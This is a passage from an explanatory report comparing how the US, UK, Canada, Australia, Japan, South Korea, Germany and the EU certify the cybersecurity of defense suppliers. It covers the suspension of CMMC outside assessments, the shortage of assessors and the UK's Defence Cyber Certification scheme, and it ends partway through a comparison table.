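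New suppliers must also pay before they have a contract. A firm with a cost-reimbursement contract may be able to charge security spending to the government, but a firm with a fixed-price contract has to build it into future bids. When companies asked, the DoD declined to promise reimbursement for reassessments. Callye Keen, who runs the small manufacturer Kform, told reporters that every year he chooses between paying for compliance and buying a robot or hiring another engineer.

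Subsidies are the obvious alternative to suspension. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that cover CMMC costs, and CSIS proposes ten-year federal loans. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* reports that a provision in the defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027 would have set up a $50 million grant program for outside assessments. That would pay for about 490 firms at the DoD's estimate of $101,752 per assessment. Fuentes and colleagues warn that the suspension may lead Congress to drop the provision.

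### Are there enough assessors?

Davies told reporters that "the math just simply doesn't math," comparing more than 100,000 companies in need of outside assessment with about 100 approved assessors. Both numbers need correcting. About 100 is the number of assessment firms, not individual assessors. In August the Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms and more than 1,100 certified individual assessors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had found 92 firms and 633 assessors in late 2025, so the workforce was growing quickly.

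The figure of 100,000 is probably too high. The SBA counted more than 120,000 small firms in its release, but wrote that Phase 2 would have required many of them to complete "either a self-assessment or a third-party assessment". The DoD had expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, which has no outside assessment. Not every firm needed a certificate by 10 November 2026 either, because the DoD would have added the requirement contract by contract until November 2028.

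Even so, the shortage looks real. The program rule requires at least three certified assessors for each assessment, so 1,100 people can form about 366 teams. If 100,000 firms needed a certificate every three years, each team would have to complete about 90 assessments a year, or one every three working days. If only one firm in five needed a certificate, each team would have to complete 18 a year, which seems manageable. The dispute therefore depends largely on how many firms need outside assessment.

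Four months before the suspension, the GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) recommended that the DoD address outside factors that could impede the program. The DoD had not shown that the assessors could meet demand, and the GAO warned that relying on waivers to cover a shortage would undermine the program's purpose, as CSIS recounts. That warning gave the DoD a reason to act before November, though slowing the schedule would also have given it more time.

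The Cyber AB proposed that the DoD increase the supply of assessments by cutting the minimum team from three assessors to two and by dropping a government background investigation that takes several months and delays new assessors. Contractors' employees handle CUI without that investigation, and assessors will usually not see any CUI.

### Markings, machinery and snapshots

Some of the burden comes from how the government marks CUI. Davies's office reported that industry and defense leaders had named inconsistent marking as a main operational difficulty. If a program office marks too much, or leaves a supplier unsure what counts as CUI, more computers and employees fall inside the assessment boundary. CSIS found that prime contractors also often demand Level 2 from subcontractors whose work involves no CUI, in case the primes share some later. Our machine shop could then need 110 protections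 to make plain brackets. The DoD could reduce this burden by marking CUI better, without changing the standard or the audit.

Davies also objected that CMMC neglects operational technology, the computers that run factory equipment. "Nowhere in CMMC was there even mention" of how to make a manufacturing line resilient, she said in September. The program rule does mention such machines, but only because of the CUI they may hold. CMMC was never meant to prevent attacks that shut down a milling machine without copying a drawing. Her criticism of the program's scope is fair, but it doesn't justify ending checks of office networks. The Cyber AB suggested adding factory systems to Level 2, which would presumably raise costs again.

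Her broadest argument was that a certificate shows only the state of a network on the days it was assessed. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, and the DoD wanted to move from point-in-time assessments toward checks that adapt as threats change. The Cyber AB largely agreed, having found after passing its own assessment that a new cloud service or an unrecorded piece of software could open a path into the network. It also said the current rule discourages contractors from improving certified systems, because they have to pay for a complete new assessment after any significant change. It proposed smaller "delta" assessments that cover only the change, and lighter requirements for firms that monitor their controls continuously.

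But a self-assessment also checks security at only one point in time, on the same three-year schedule as an outside certificate. Davies's argument supports continuous monitoring rather than replacing outside assessors with the contractors themselves, which is the only change the suspension has made.

### The accreditation body's reply

The Cyber AB's main argument is that the DoD can only trust its suppliers, inspect them itself, or send accredited outsiders to do it. Its chief executive, Matthew Travis, wrote that government inspectors cannot cover the whole industry and that contractors' self-assessments have already failed. His letter includes no data on that failure, though in June 2026 the contractor Logzone paid about $500,000 to settle allegations over a near-perfect score that a DoD audit had contradicted.

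The Cyber AB reported that its staff had assessed their own network less rigorously than the inspectors who came later. It noted an "inherent conflict of interest" when employees must report their own shortcomings to their bosses. Outside assessors also have a conflict, because their clients pay them, but they do not have to report their own mistakes.

The letter also cites about 2,000 Level 2 certificates issued since early 2025 as proof that small companies can meet the standard. It adds that about 80% of the assessment firms are small businesses themselves, and the DoD's inspectors test them against the same 110 requirements. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 2,000 firms sought certificates before most contracts required them and were probably the best prepared. The assessment firms count as small under the size standard for computer services, but they work in cybersecurity,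 so their position differs from that of a machine shop with no IT department. The Cyber AB also acknowledged that some would-be assessment firms had failed.

The organization has a clear financial interest. It is the program's only accreditation body, works under a DoD contract, and represents businesses whose income depends on outside assessment. It asked the DoD to preserve the value of existing certificates and to let assessments continue during any rewrite of the rules, arguing that those businesses would "most surely" not survive another long break. Its proposal to abolish Level 1 would cost assessors nothing, since contractors already assess themselves at that level. Other proposals, including smaller teams and credit for security certificates that a contractor already holds, deserve more weight because they would reduce assessors' revenue.

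The Cyber AB was blunter about costs than the DoD. It wrote that implementing and maintaining the standard is the most daunting expense, and that none of its changes to the audit would "drastically reduce costs". For larger savings, it suggested tax credits, grants, or a secure system run by the government or a prime contractor, where small suppliers could work on drawings without storing them. Arrington (2026), a former DoD chief information officer, also argued for reform without loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*.

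### The position in December 2026

The DoD's original date for Phase 2, 10 November, has passed, and outside assessments are still suspended. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) made the task force's ideas public on 27 October, reporting that the group had outlined short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems, a security vendor that sells CMMC services, summarized that article and one from the day before in *CMMC Pause*.

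The short-term options are more consistent guidance for assessors, better CUI marking, and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. Longer-term options include credit for work done under other security frameworks, different deadlines for fixing gaps, and a move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. By the end of October, the DoD had approved none of these options and set no new date.

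The reporting also weakened the DoD's original explanation. Internal DoD summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from defense contractors. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect. Some cited the price of outside assessments, but contractors would still face most of the expenses described in the responses even without an audit.

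A narrower Phase 2 would ease the assessor shortage by reserving the 1,100 assessors for the contracts where a theft would matter most. It would do much less to reduce costs, because excluded firms would still have to meet all 110 requirements. Any lasting change to the program rule would probably require formal rulemaking, and the last round kept the assessment industry waiting for three years.

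## How does the United Kingdom certify its defense suppliers?

While the DoD has suspended outside assessments, the British Ministry of Defence is adding them. It opened its Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) scheme in May 2025 and has asked every supplier to hold at least the lowest certificate by 31 December 2026. The certificate is the newest part of an older arrangement, in which the ministry gives each contract a risk level, publishes a list of protections for that level, and requires the supplier to have them as a condition of the contract.

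### The partnership and its model

That arrangement is the Cyber Security Model, developed by the Defence Cyber Protection Partnership (DCPP). *Interim DCPP Cyber Security Model process*, a guide from the technology trade association techUK, defines the partnership as a collaboration between the Ministry of Defence, other government departments and industry to protect the ministry's information in the supply chain. The ministry's *DCPP concept of operations* (2017) already contained the model's central idea that whoever awards a contract assesses its risk, and that a supplier that subcontracts part of the work assesses the risk of each subcontract, down to the last firm in the chain.

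In June 2021, while it waited for a new online tool, the ministry switched to an interim process in which suppliers sent in forms or PDFs. It paused yearly renewals and, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Interim Process in support of DEFCON 658*, the duty to repeat the process for most new subcontracts. The pause lasted until 3 December 2025, when version 4 of the model took effect under the Ministry of Defence's *Implementation of CSM (v4) and revocation of Interim measures* (2025). For those four and a half years, the ministry probably learned little about firms several tiers down the supply chain, such as our machine shop.

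### One contract, followed down the chain

Suppose the ministry orders a submarine, and the builder plans to buy valve bodies from the forty-person machine shop in Sheffield. The ministry's project team first assesses the cyber risk of the whole order, which produces a cyber risk profile, a level from 0 to 3. Bidders usually find the level and a reference number in the invitation to tender, according to the Ministry of Defence's web page *Cyber Security Model*.

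Each bidder then fills in a Supplier Assurance Questionnaire for that level, a self-assessment on the ministry's online tool. The software scores the answers immediately and shows the bidder whether it complies. A bidder that falls short must submit a Cyber Improvement Plan, which sets out when it will comply or why it cannot. The ministry considers the plan when it chooses a supplier, and the agreed plan becomes part of the contract. The winner repeats the questionnaire within a month after each anniversary of the award.

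Unlike CMMC, the British process has no minimum score and no standard deadline for closing gaps. In its notice on version 4, the Ministry of Defence told project teams to consider the new requirements when setting deadlines during the first year. This flexibility makes it easier for a small firm to win work while it improves, but much depends on how strict the official it deals with is.

The submarine builder now assesses the machine shop using the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model Flowdown Risk Assessment* (2025), a form with ten main questions. The builder states how much the order is worth, what would happen to the submarine if the shop failed, and how easily another firm could take over. It also states whether the shop will log in to non-public ministry or builder systems, and whether it will administer them. The builder then estimates how much information marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE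 the shop will hold. OFFICIAL is the lowest British classification and covers most government business, and SENSITIVE marks items that need more care. Up to 100 simple, low-risk files count as "limited", and anything regular counts as "routine". Another question covers material with its own special rules, including American CUI.

The ministry publishes these questions but not the formula that turns the answers into a level. The builder answers them separately for each order. The Sheffield shop might hold ten small batches of drawings for ten customers, each batch classed as "limited". A supplier with several contracts needs certification only at the highest level that any one of them carries, so ten contracts rated low still require only low-level certification. The model therefore measures aggregation, the problem in the Sea Dragon theft, only within a single order.

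Once the shop has its level and reference number, it completes its own questionnaire. If it falls short, it agrees an improvement plan with the builder, which the ministry's project team must be able to see. If the shop sends the valve bodies out for coating, it does the same risk assessment on the coating firm.

### The contract condition

Defence condition 658, one of the ministry's standard contract terms, makes the model binding. The October 2022 edition, *DEFCON 658* (Ministry of Defence, 2022), requires a contractor to comply with the ministry's list of controls, or with its agreed improvement plan, and to put equivalent terms into relevant subcontracts. The ministry has since updated the condition, so some details below may have changed.

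The British rule on reporting incidents is stricter than the American one in two respects. First, a contractor must notify the ministry's defense industry reporting center in writing as soon as it knows or believes that an incident has happened or may have happened, though it can supply the details in stages. The American rule, Clause 7012, allows 72 hours from discovery. Second, a British subcontractor must also tell its customer, so the submarine builder would learn that the shop had lost drawings, whereas an American shop need only pass on a reference number.

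The British condition is more lenient about checking subcontractors. Where it is reasonable, a contractor may rely on a subcontractor's own statement that it complies, and the contractor does not breach its contract if that statement turns out to be false. This is fair to a contractor with hundreds of suppliers, but it gives the contractor little reason to verify their statements.

The ministry can audit a contractor once per calendar year while the contractor still holds its information, and again after an incident. It tries to give 15 days' notice, and its auditors may not use the contractor's systems unsupervised. Each side pays its own costs, but the contractor pays both sides' costs if the audit finds a material breach. Contractors must keep their records for six years after the contract ends.

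The condition also lets the ministry revise the controls or raise a contract's risk profile at its own discretion, but either party can then ask to change the price. A small firm with a fixed-price American contract would probably welcome such a term.

### The controls in Issue 4

Defence Standard 05-138 (Def Stan 05-138) lists the controls. Its third issue, from June 2021, had five risk profiles: "not applicable", "very low", "low", "moderate" and "high". Issue 4, the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Standard for Suppliers* (2024), replaced them with four levels and new controls for each. The ministry published it in May 2024 for information only and began to apply it with version 4 of the model in December 2025.

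The standard's acknowledgements list the DCPP's working group on controls, the US Defense Contract Management Agency (the parent of DIBCAC), and SP 800-171 and SP 800-172. The Ministry of Defence's *Mapping document* shows where the British controls correspond to these and other standards.

| Level | Assessed risk | Controls | Cyber Essentials certificate needed | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
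| 0, Basic | Very low | 3 | Standard | 7 pages |
| 1, Foundational | Low to moderate | 101 | Standard | 56 pages |
| 2, Advanced | High | 139 | Plus | 73 pages |
| 3, Expert | Substantial | 144 | Plus | 72 pages |

The page counts come from the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model Question Sets* (2026). The introduction to Issue 4 gives 138 and 143 controls for the top two levels, but its table gives 139 and 144, the figures the certification scheme uses.

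The three controls at Level 0 are a Cyber Essentials certificate, compliance with UK data protection law, and systems that can withstand a cyberattack or a breakdown. The security part of the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model Supplier Assurance Questionnaire (SAQ) Level 0* (2025) has five yes-or-no questions. One is whether the firm has "built resilience into its systems to meet its resilience needs", and probably few firms would answer no.

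Level 1 adds 98 controls. Among other things, the firm must lock an account for at least 15 minutes after ten failed logins, scan for vulnerabilities every month, keep event logs for a year, and have experts try to break into its internet-facing systems at least once a year. Multifactor authentication is required only for remote connections and remote maintenance. The shop's night-shift terminal would not need a second proof of identity until Level 2, which extends the requirement to critical and sensitive systems.

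Level 2 also adds a yearly exfiltration test, in which the firm must check whether data can leave through the edge of its network by authorized or covert channels. A tester might attach a dummy drawing to an email, then try to hide the same drawing in what looks like ordinary web traffic. Few requirements are more relevant to what happened to the Navy's contractor. Suppliers at Level 1 do not have to run the test, though they may well hold sensitive drawings.

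British Level 3 differs from Level 2 by only six controls, one of which replaces a weaker version. The firm must monitor its systems around the clock, collect threat intelligence, manage accounts automatically, and use tools that detect misconfigured equipment and unauthorized changes to critical software. It must also consider whether it needs backup network connections. CMMC Level 3 adds 24 requirements, but the two counts are not directly comparable because the schemes' levels do not match. For example, CMMC requires yearly simulated attacks only at Level 3, while British Level 1 requires a narrower yearly attack test.

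### From ministry data to the whole company

Under Issue 3, a supplier had to protect "MOD Identifiable Information", meaning electronic information that could reveal a British military capability, activity or person and that the ministry wanted protected. Issue 4 covers the supplier's entire corporate environment. The change makes sense because criminals who encrypted the valve shop's order book and payroll could stop deliveries to the submarine builder without touching a drawing.

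A standard that covers everything is hard to apply, and suppliers asked for clarification. On 30 March 2026 the Ministry of Defence issued notice 2026/01, *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative*, which temporarily replaced the text on scope. The controls now apply to the "business-critical operations" of one legal entity, meaning the activities, systems, assets and processes whose loss or compromise would materially harm the supplier's ability to operate. Each supplier decides which ones qualify and must justify its choice. If it relies on an outside service, such as a cloud provider, it needs evidence that the service also meets the controls.

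The British boundary is therefore quite different from the American one. The shop could not limit it to a few isolated computers, because a certificate has to cover every essential function, including those that serve civilian customers. The boundary would include the bookkeeper's laptop if the shop cannot run without invoicing. It would also include the milling machine, though the assessor may accept other safeguards where a control does not suit factory equipment. Davies's complaint that CMMC overlooks the machines on the factory floor would apply less in Britain.

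However, the clarified definition has a weakness, because it depends on whether the supplier could keep operating, and theft often doesn't disrupt operations. If an intruder copied the shop's archive of valve drawings from a finished contract, the shop would open as usual the next morning. The firm could argue in good faith that the archive is not business-critical, and the ministry's definition of data in the same notice covers only what the supplier needs to carry out its essential functions. On the wording of the notice alone, the archive seems to fall outside the definition, though an assessor can challenge the firm's argument, and a contract can impose further duties through a Security Aspects Letter, which lists the sensitive parts of a contract.

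### What Cyber Essentials requires

Every level of the British scheme starts from Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate open to organizations in any sector. It covers five technical areas: firewalls, secure configuration of devices, security updates, control of user accounts, and protection against malicious software. For example, firms must install updates for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days and use multifactor authentication for cloud services.

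For the standard Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire about itself each year, according to *Preview the Self-Assessment questions for Cyber Essentials* from IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government. A board member or owner must approve the answers, and an assessor marks them without testing the network. For Cyber Essentials Plus, which Levels 2 and 3 require, an assessor runs technical tests on the firm's systems.

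The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, recommends the scheme to companies that want assurance about their suppliers. NCSC claims in *Secure your supply chain* that certified suppliers have protection against "most common cyber attacks". An attack by a state intelligence service targeting a submarine supplier is not common, so the certificate is suitable on its own only for very low risk, which is how the ministry uses it.

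### How a supplier earns a DCC certificate

A DCC certificate shows that someone other than the supplier has checked the controls. IASME developed the scheme with the ministry, and it trains and approves the certification bodies, the private firms that carry out the assessments. Level 0 opened first, and the higher levels followed from late July 2025 (IASME, 2025). A firm can go straight to any level, but moving to a higher one later requires a complete new assessment.

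The firm first writes a statement of what the certificate will cover and why anything is left out, then chooses a certification body. The assessment has two phases, which IASME's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls theoretical and practical. In the theoretical phase, the firm explains how it meets each control and submits evidence. This phase does not count toward the result, and the assessor may allow the firm to correct its answers. In the practical phase, which decides the outcome, the assessor verifies that the controls work as the firm described, using samples that the certification body picks at random. The American rules also let a firm correct problems late in the process, but an unscored first phase should catch misunderstandings earlier and at lower cost.

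The certificate lasts three years. Each year the firm must renew Cyber Essentials and attest that it still meets the controls and that its scope has not changed much. Between full assessments, the ministry relies on the firm's attestation for most controls, as the DoD does, though the yearly Cyber Essentials Plus test provides some new evidence at the top two levels.

As in CMMC, the supplier chooses and pays its assessor. To limit the conflict of interest, IASME allows a certification body to point out gaps at a firm it assesses, but not to help fix them or manage the firm's defenses. IASME sets no standard prices because the work varies with the firm's size and readiness. The ministry has published no cost estimate like the DoD's, so a supplier has to ask for quotes to find out what Level 1 will cost.

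According to IASME, no DCC level is a self-assessment. This is a real difference from the questionnaire at Levels 1 to 3, but it means less at Level 0, where the main control is a Cyber Essentials certificate that the firm obtained by answering questions about itself. The Level 0 assessor checks that this certificate covers the right systems and then looks at two broadly worded controls.

### What the certificate is good for

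Until March 2026 suppliers had no general assurance that a buyer would accept the certificate. Notice 2026/02, the Ministry of Defence's *Use of Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) as assurance of control requirements* (2026), requires buyers to treat a valid certificate at or above the required level as proof that the supplier meets the controls under DEFCON 658. A Level 2 certificate therefore satisfies every contract the firm holds at Levels 0, 1 and 2. The submarine builder also benefits, because it can ask for a certificate instead of relying on the shop's word.

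Certification has not yet reduced suppliers' paperwork. The Ministry of Defence confirms on its page about the model that certified suppliers must still complete the whole questionnaire because the online tool does not yet recognize certificates. A Sheffield shop with a Level 1 certificate would still have to work through the 56-page set of questions, many of which its assessor had already asked.

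### Is certification mandatory?

As of December 2026, suppliers must meet the cybersecurity controls wherever a contract contains DEFCON 658, but they do not all need a certificate. The Ministry of Defence can make certification a condition of a particular tender, and it tells suppliers to expect this more often.

Eleanor Fairford, the Ministry of Defence's director of cyber defense and risk, wrote in the ministry's blog post *One Year of Defence Cyber Certification* (8 May 2026) that she had "asked all industry partners to achieve Level 0 DCC certification by 31st December 2026". She added that prime contractors should schedule any higher levels for their subcontractors after that date. The ministry repeated the request in a July post, and neither post mentions a penalty. Logiq (2026), a consultancy that helps firms prepare for certification, advised clients in August to treat the date as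 an operational deadline but acknowledged that it was not yet a universal contractual requirement.

In practice, suppliers may have less choice than the word "asked" suggests. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Improvement Plan (CIP)* guidance, a supplier without a certificate at the required level must submit an improvement plan. Read literally, this applies even to a firm whose questionnaire shows that it has every control, which would make certification the default and the plan a substitute. Notice 2026/01 also anticipates that Level 0 will become a baseline requirement, but gives no date.

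### How many suppliers have certificates?

Neither the Ministry of Defence nor IASME has announced a total number of certificates, and the anniversary post of May 2026 reports only that the scheme had gathered "real momentum". The construction company Morgan Sindall was the first organization to obtain a certificate. In July 2026, about a year after Level 3 opened, the ministry announced in *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026) that Lockheed Martin had received the first certificate at that level.

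The post includes an interview with James Shortle, a Lockheed Martin security officer, who found it complicated to decide what the certificate should cover in such a large company. He counted more than 300 separate requirements at Level 3, each needing several pieces of evidence. This is a favorable account on the ministry's own blog, but it suggests that meeting the 144 controls takes a lot of work, even for one of the world's largest defense companies.

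The missing total matters because the December date is so close. Without it, supporters of the British scheme have no figure to compare with the Cyber AB's count of American certificates, and outsiders would find it hard to spot a slow start. The government's *Cyber Essentials management information* gives quarterly counts of Cyber Essentials certificates, but that scheme is open to every industry.

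In November 2026 the government announced a £2.4 million fund that will give small and medium-sized firms 75% off Cyber Essentials certification, the first step in supplier certification, according to *UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification* (Chapman, 2026). The announcement came eight weeks before the ministry's date for Level 0.

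## What have Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and European allies set up?

Britain wrote its own list of controls. Canada adopted the American standard almost unchanged, along with CMMC's three levels, private assessors and yearly affirmations. Japan based its standard on the same American one, but its defense ministry checks compliance itself. South Korea has planned a counterpart to CMMC. Australia and Germany apply national rules.

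### Canada

The Canadian government funded its Program for Cyber Security Certification in the 2023 budget and introduced it to the public in March 2025. Level 1 opened on 1 April 2026. The government plans to put Level 2, which requires an outside assessment, into select defense contracts from spring 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Program Overview* describes the levels as follows:

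- **Level 1:** 13 controls, which the supplier checks itself every year.
- **Level 2:** 98 controls, which an accredited private body checks.
- **Level 3:** 200 controls, which the Department of National Defence checks.

Assessments at the two upper levels are valid for three years, and suppliers affirm their compliance annually in between. Both levels are still in development, and the figure of 200 controls may change. In its April announcement, the government counted only 172 controls in the two NIST standards that Canada drew on.

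A supplier needs a certificate only if its contract requires one. Canadian officials are to assess the cyber risk of each National Defence contract and state the required certification level in the request for proposals. Prime contractors must apply the requirements to their suppliers and are responsible for their compliance, according to the law firm Fasken's summary, *Phase 1 Launch of the Cyber Security Certification Program* (2025).

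The program protects "specified information", the Canadian equivalent of CUI, which is any unclassified information that a federal authority identifies in the contract as needing protection, such as technical data on military goods. Unlike many American suppliers, a Canadian supplier should be able to tell from the contract which files it must protect, if the official who wrote it identified them carefully.

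The requirements come from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Protecting specified information in non-Government of Canada systems and organizations* (2025), which took effect on 2 April 2025. The center reports "no substantial technical changes" from SP 800-171, but it followed Revision 3, while the DoD still enforces Revision 2. Revision 3 has 17 families of requirements instead of 14. The three new families cover planning, the acquisition of systems and services, and supply chain risk. Some requirements contain blanks, such as the number of days after which a firm must disable an unused account. If the government does not fill in a blank, the supplier does, so two firms could meet the same requirement with different limits.

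If our forty-person machine shop were in Ontario, Level 1 would require it to list its user accounts and devices, lock up printed drawings, install updates and wipe old disks. The shop would also need multifactor authentication for administrators and for any system that stores specified information, which the American Level 1 does not require. The night shift could not share a password, because each user must have a private login.

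A firm that already knows the standard can finish the self-assessment in less than an hour, according to the Government of Canada's *How to meet Level 1 cyber security certification requirements*. The firm keeps evidence such as visitor logs and screenshots of its firewall settings for at least a year. The page's instructions on timing are confusing, because they require the self-assessment at contract award and "not during the bidding process" but also tell the firm to provide proof when it submits a bid.

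The Standards Council of Canada, a federal body, will accredit the Level 2 assessors. It was due to start taking their applications in the year to March 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *Additional information and support for suppliers about cyber security*. That leaves little time before the first Level 2 contracts. Canada could face the same shortage of assessors as the United States, though it plans to add the requirement gradually and may extend Levels 1 and 2 to all defense contracts only after hearing from industry.

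Canada may accept a valid American CMMC status after confirming that the assessment covered the right systems, and it reserves the right to check individual controls. It decides case by case, so a supplier cannot be sure of the result when it bids. Because the DoD has suspended outside assessments, a Level 2 CMMC status can now be based on the firm's own assessment, and the Canadian rules do not specify whether such a status could replace an outside check. The United States does not accept Canadian certificates.

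That refusal set the program back. Canada had designed it expecting American recognition and had to redesign it in early 2025, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification* (2026). By mid-2025 the program had completed seven of 26 planned deliverables, two of them late. Nine more were due or delayed, and the rest were not yet due. Nobody had found a contract to test Level 1 on. Staff told the evaluators that the program lacked cybersecurity experts, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which has them, had received no money for the work. The evaluators interviewed nine officials and no contractors, so their report is better evidence of how the government managed the program than of what suppliers think of it.

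The best available cost figures come from a consultation in May 2024, in which 46% of subcontractors expected to spend less than 50,000 Canadian dollars and 29% of consultants projected between 150,000 and 175,000. Neither figure is very reliable, because the standard had not yet been published, subcontractors may not have known what they lacked, and consultants earn money from the work.

Canada has not announced a suspension in response to the American one. In September 2026 Frank Balonis, security chief of the software vendor Kiteworks, still expected Level 2 in 2027, according to ChannelBuzz.ca's *Frank Balonis on why Canadian partners need to start CPCSC prep now* (2026). Balonis also described a requirement that Canadian defense data stay in Canada. The official Level 1 guidance only calls for firms to learn where their cloud provider stores data and which foreign countries can access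 it. The guidance is the safer source, since Kiteworks sells products for such requirements.

Certifying suppliers does not protect the data they hand to the government. On 30 November 2026, Canada disclosed an attack on NEXCOL, the government website where companies apply for permits to export military goods. The attackers accessed 125,000 documents and stole data from an estimated 4,600 people and businesses, according to *Why some defence companies feel exposed after the AI Cyberattack on Canada* (Trinh, 2026). One chief executive told Trinh that the combined files could give a foreign intelligence service a detailed picture of Canada's defense industry. The Sea Dragon theft raised the same aggregation problem, but in this case the government had collected the material.

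### Australia

Australia certifies the company as well as its computers. Members of its Defence Industry Security Program must meet rules on management, staff and premises in addition to cybersecurity, and a senior executive must be able to obtain a security clearance. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Industry Security Program* (2026) makes membership compulsory for a firm that:

- needs access to material classified PROTECTED or higher;
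- supplies, maintains, stores or transports weapons or explosives;
- guards defense sites;
- belongs to the approved community under Australia's defense trade treaty with the United States; or
- has a contract that requires membership.

An Australian machine shop with unclassified valve drawings would therefore have to join only if its contract required it, whereas in the United States, having the drawings would be enough to bring it under the rules. Any Australian business may apply, even without a defense contract, and membership is free.

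The cybersecurity requirements are based on the Essential Eight, a list of protections from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Members must allow only approved programs to run, update applications and operating systems, restrict macros in Office documents, tighten the settings of common software, limit administrator accounts, use multifactor authentication and keep backups. They must reach Maturity Level 2 on the directorate's scale. Until 15 November 2025, the Australian Department of Defence assessed members against only four of the eight protections.

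The department's Essential Eight questionnaire covers 107 controls, only three fewer than SP 800-171, but they focus on how intruders get in and take control. None of the eight strategies covers encrypting stored files, and backups mainly help a firm recover from an attack, so they would not stop anyone from copying a drawing.

The boundary also differs from CMMC's. At the entry level, the Essential Eight apply to the corporate systems that a firm uses to correspond with the department, including the bookkeeper's laptop if she emails invoices to the department from it. Read literally, this rule would exclude a separate server that holds drawings but sends no messages, although CMMC would start with that server. Members' wider duties to protect defense information would still cover it.

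Government staff check both applicants and members. An applicant fills in the questionnaire, submits its security documents and answers questions by telephone. The department then assesses the firm's cybersecurity at that point in time and, if it falls short, agrees an improvement plan with the firm. Members report on their own compliance every year. The department also selects some members, based on risk, for desk audits or "deep dive" audits with site visits. It can suspend a member that does not fix the problems auditors find.

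Under this approach, suppliers pay no assessor's fee, and the department helps them improve as well as assessing them. The Australian Department of Defence's *Industry Engagement Update* (September 2026) described a member that took six months to reach Maturity Level 2 while working closely with the department's assessors. The department chose the example and did not give the firm's size or costs. Six months of regular contact with one member suggests the method would be hard to extend to thousands of firms at once.

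Australia used to be more open to foreign standards. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Cyber Accreditations Standards Fact sheet* (2021), an applicant could choose to meet four of the Essential Eight strategies, SP 800-171, the British Def Stan 05-138, or the international ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002. Under the current rules, the foreign and international standards "are not equivalent to the Essential 8". A firm may reuse its documents as partial evidence, but it still has to show that it meets all eight strategies.

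Companies that already hold an accreditation recognized under a security agreement between Australia and another country do not need membership. A foreign company with such an accreditation may therefore be exempt from the Essential Eight check, but an Australian company that meets the same foreign cyber standard is not.

The standard will soon change again. In June 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) opened a consultation on a successor, the "Essentials" series, starting with office computing. The agency's Chris Horlyck expected to retire the Essential Eight in about 24 months, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. He said the directorate designed it before cloud services were common. He also confirmed a long-standing complaint that the agency kept adding requirements to existing maturity levels, which made organizations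 appear to slip backward when their security had not worsened. The defense program's rules already provide for a move to the newer version.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan's Ministry of Defense adopted its Defense Industry Cybersecurity Standard in April 2022 and has applied it to new contracts since the fiscal year that began in April 2023. The ministry's procurement arm, the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency, modeled it on SP 800-171. Earlier Japanese rules focused on keeping intruders out, while the new standard also covers detecting intrusions, responding to them and recovering from them.

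Japan's standard binds contractors and subcontractors that handle "information to be protected", a category of sensitive material below the level of legally defined secrets. It adopts the American controls, but the defense ministry, rather than private assessors, reviews contractors' security rules and can audit the firms. Under a 2023 law to strengthen the defense industry, the government can also pay for suppliers' approved cybersecurity improvements, which goes further than the grants a few American states offer.

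A South Korean law in force since 2016 requires firms holding designated defense technology to protect it and lets the government inspect them. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration, which buys the country's weapons, has planned a certification system called K-CMMC, modeled on the American one. Korean shipbuilders and arms makers, which want American work, could prepare for both systems at once, but they would still need the American assessment unless the DoD agreed to recognize the Korean certificate.

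### Germany and the EU's NIS2 directive

Germany treats much comparable material as classified. Its lowest classification, VS-NfD, means roughly "classified, for official use only". A firm does not need a facility clearance for this work. Instead, the customer attaches a government leaflet to the contract, and the leaflet's rules bind both the firm and its subcontractors. The firm may give files only to people who need them, must instruct those people in the rules, and must encrypt files in transit with products that the Federal Office for Information Security has approved.

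The firm is largely responsible for confirming that its own computers comply, so for a small supplier the German system resembles a self-assessment without a score. Germany and its partners also match their lowest classification levels under bilateral security agreements. A German shop can use these matched levels to know how to handle a partner's file, but they are no assurance that the shop's network is secure.

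The NIS2 directive, a 2022 EU law, sets general cybersecurity duties for medium and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport and some manufacturing. It is not a European CMMC, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. Covered organizations must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and be able to handle incidents and restore their systems. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

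NIS2 covers defense suppliers only if what they make falls within its listed sectors. Its manufacturing sectors include electronics, machinery, ships, aircraft and military vehicles, but not weapons and ammunition as such. A company that makes a missile's electronics may therefore have duties that an ammunition plant does not. Member states can also exempt firms' defense work from the security and reporting duties.

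The directive doesn't require a certificate, a particular standard such as SP 800-171, or special protection for a ministry's drawings. For manufacturers, authorities mainly step in after receiving evidence of a violation. A machine shop with forty employees would usually be too small to be covered, though a larger customer might pass on some of its duties by contract. The rules depend on national laws, which governments had to adopt by October 2024. Germany's law took effect in December 2025.

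### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who must comply | Standard | Who checks | Since when | Does a foreign cyber certificate count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Suppliers whose defense contract names a level | Canadian version of SP 800-171, Revision 3 | The supplier, an accredited private body or National Defence, depending on the level | Level 1 from April 2026; Level 2 planned for spring 2027 | American CMMC status, case by case |
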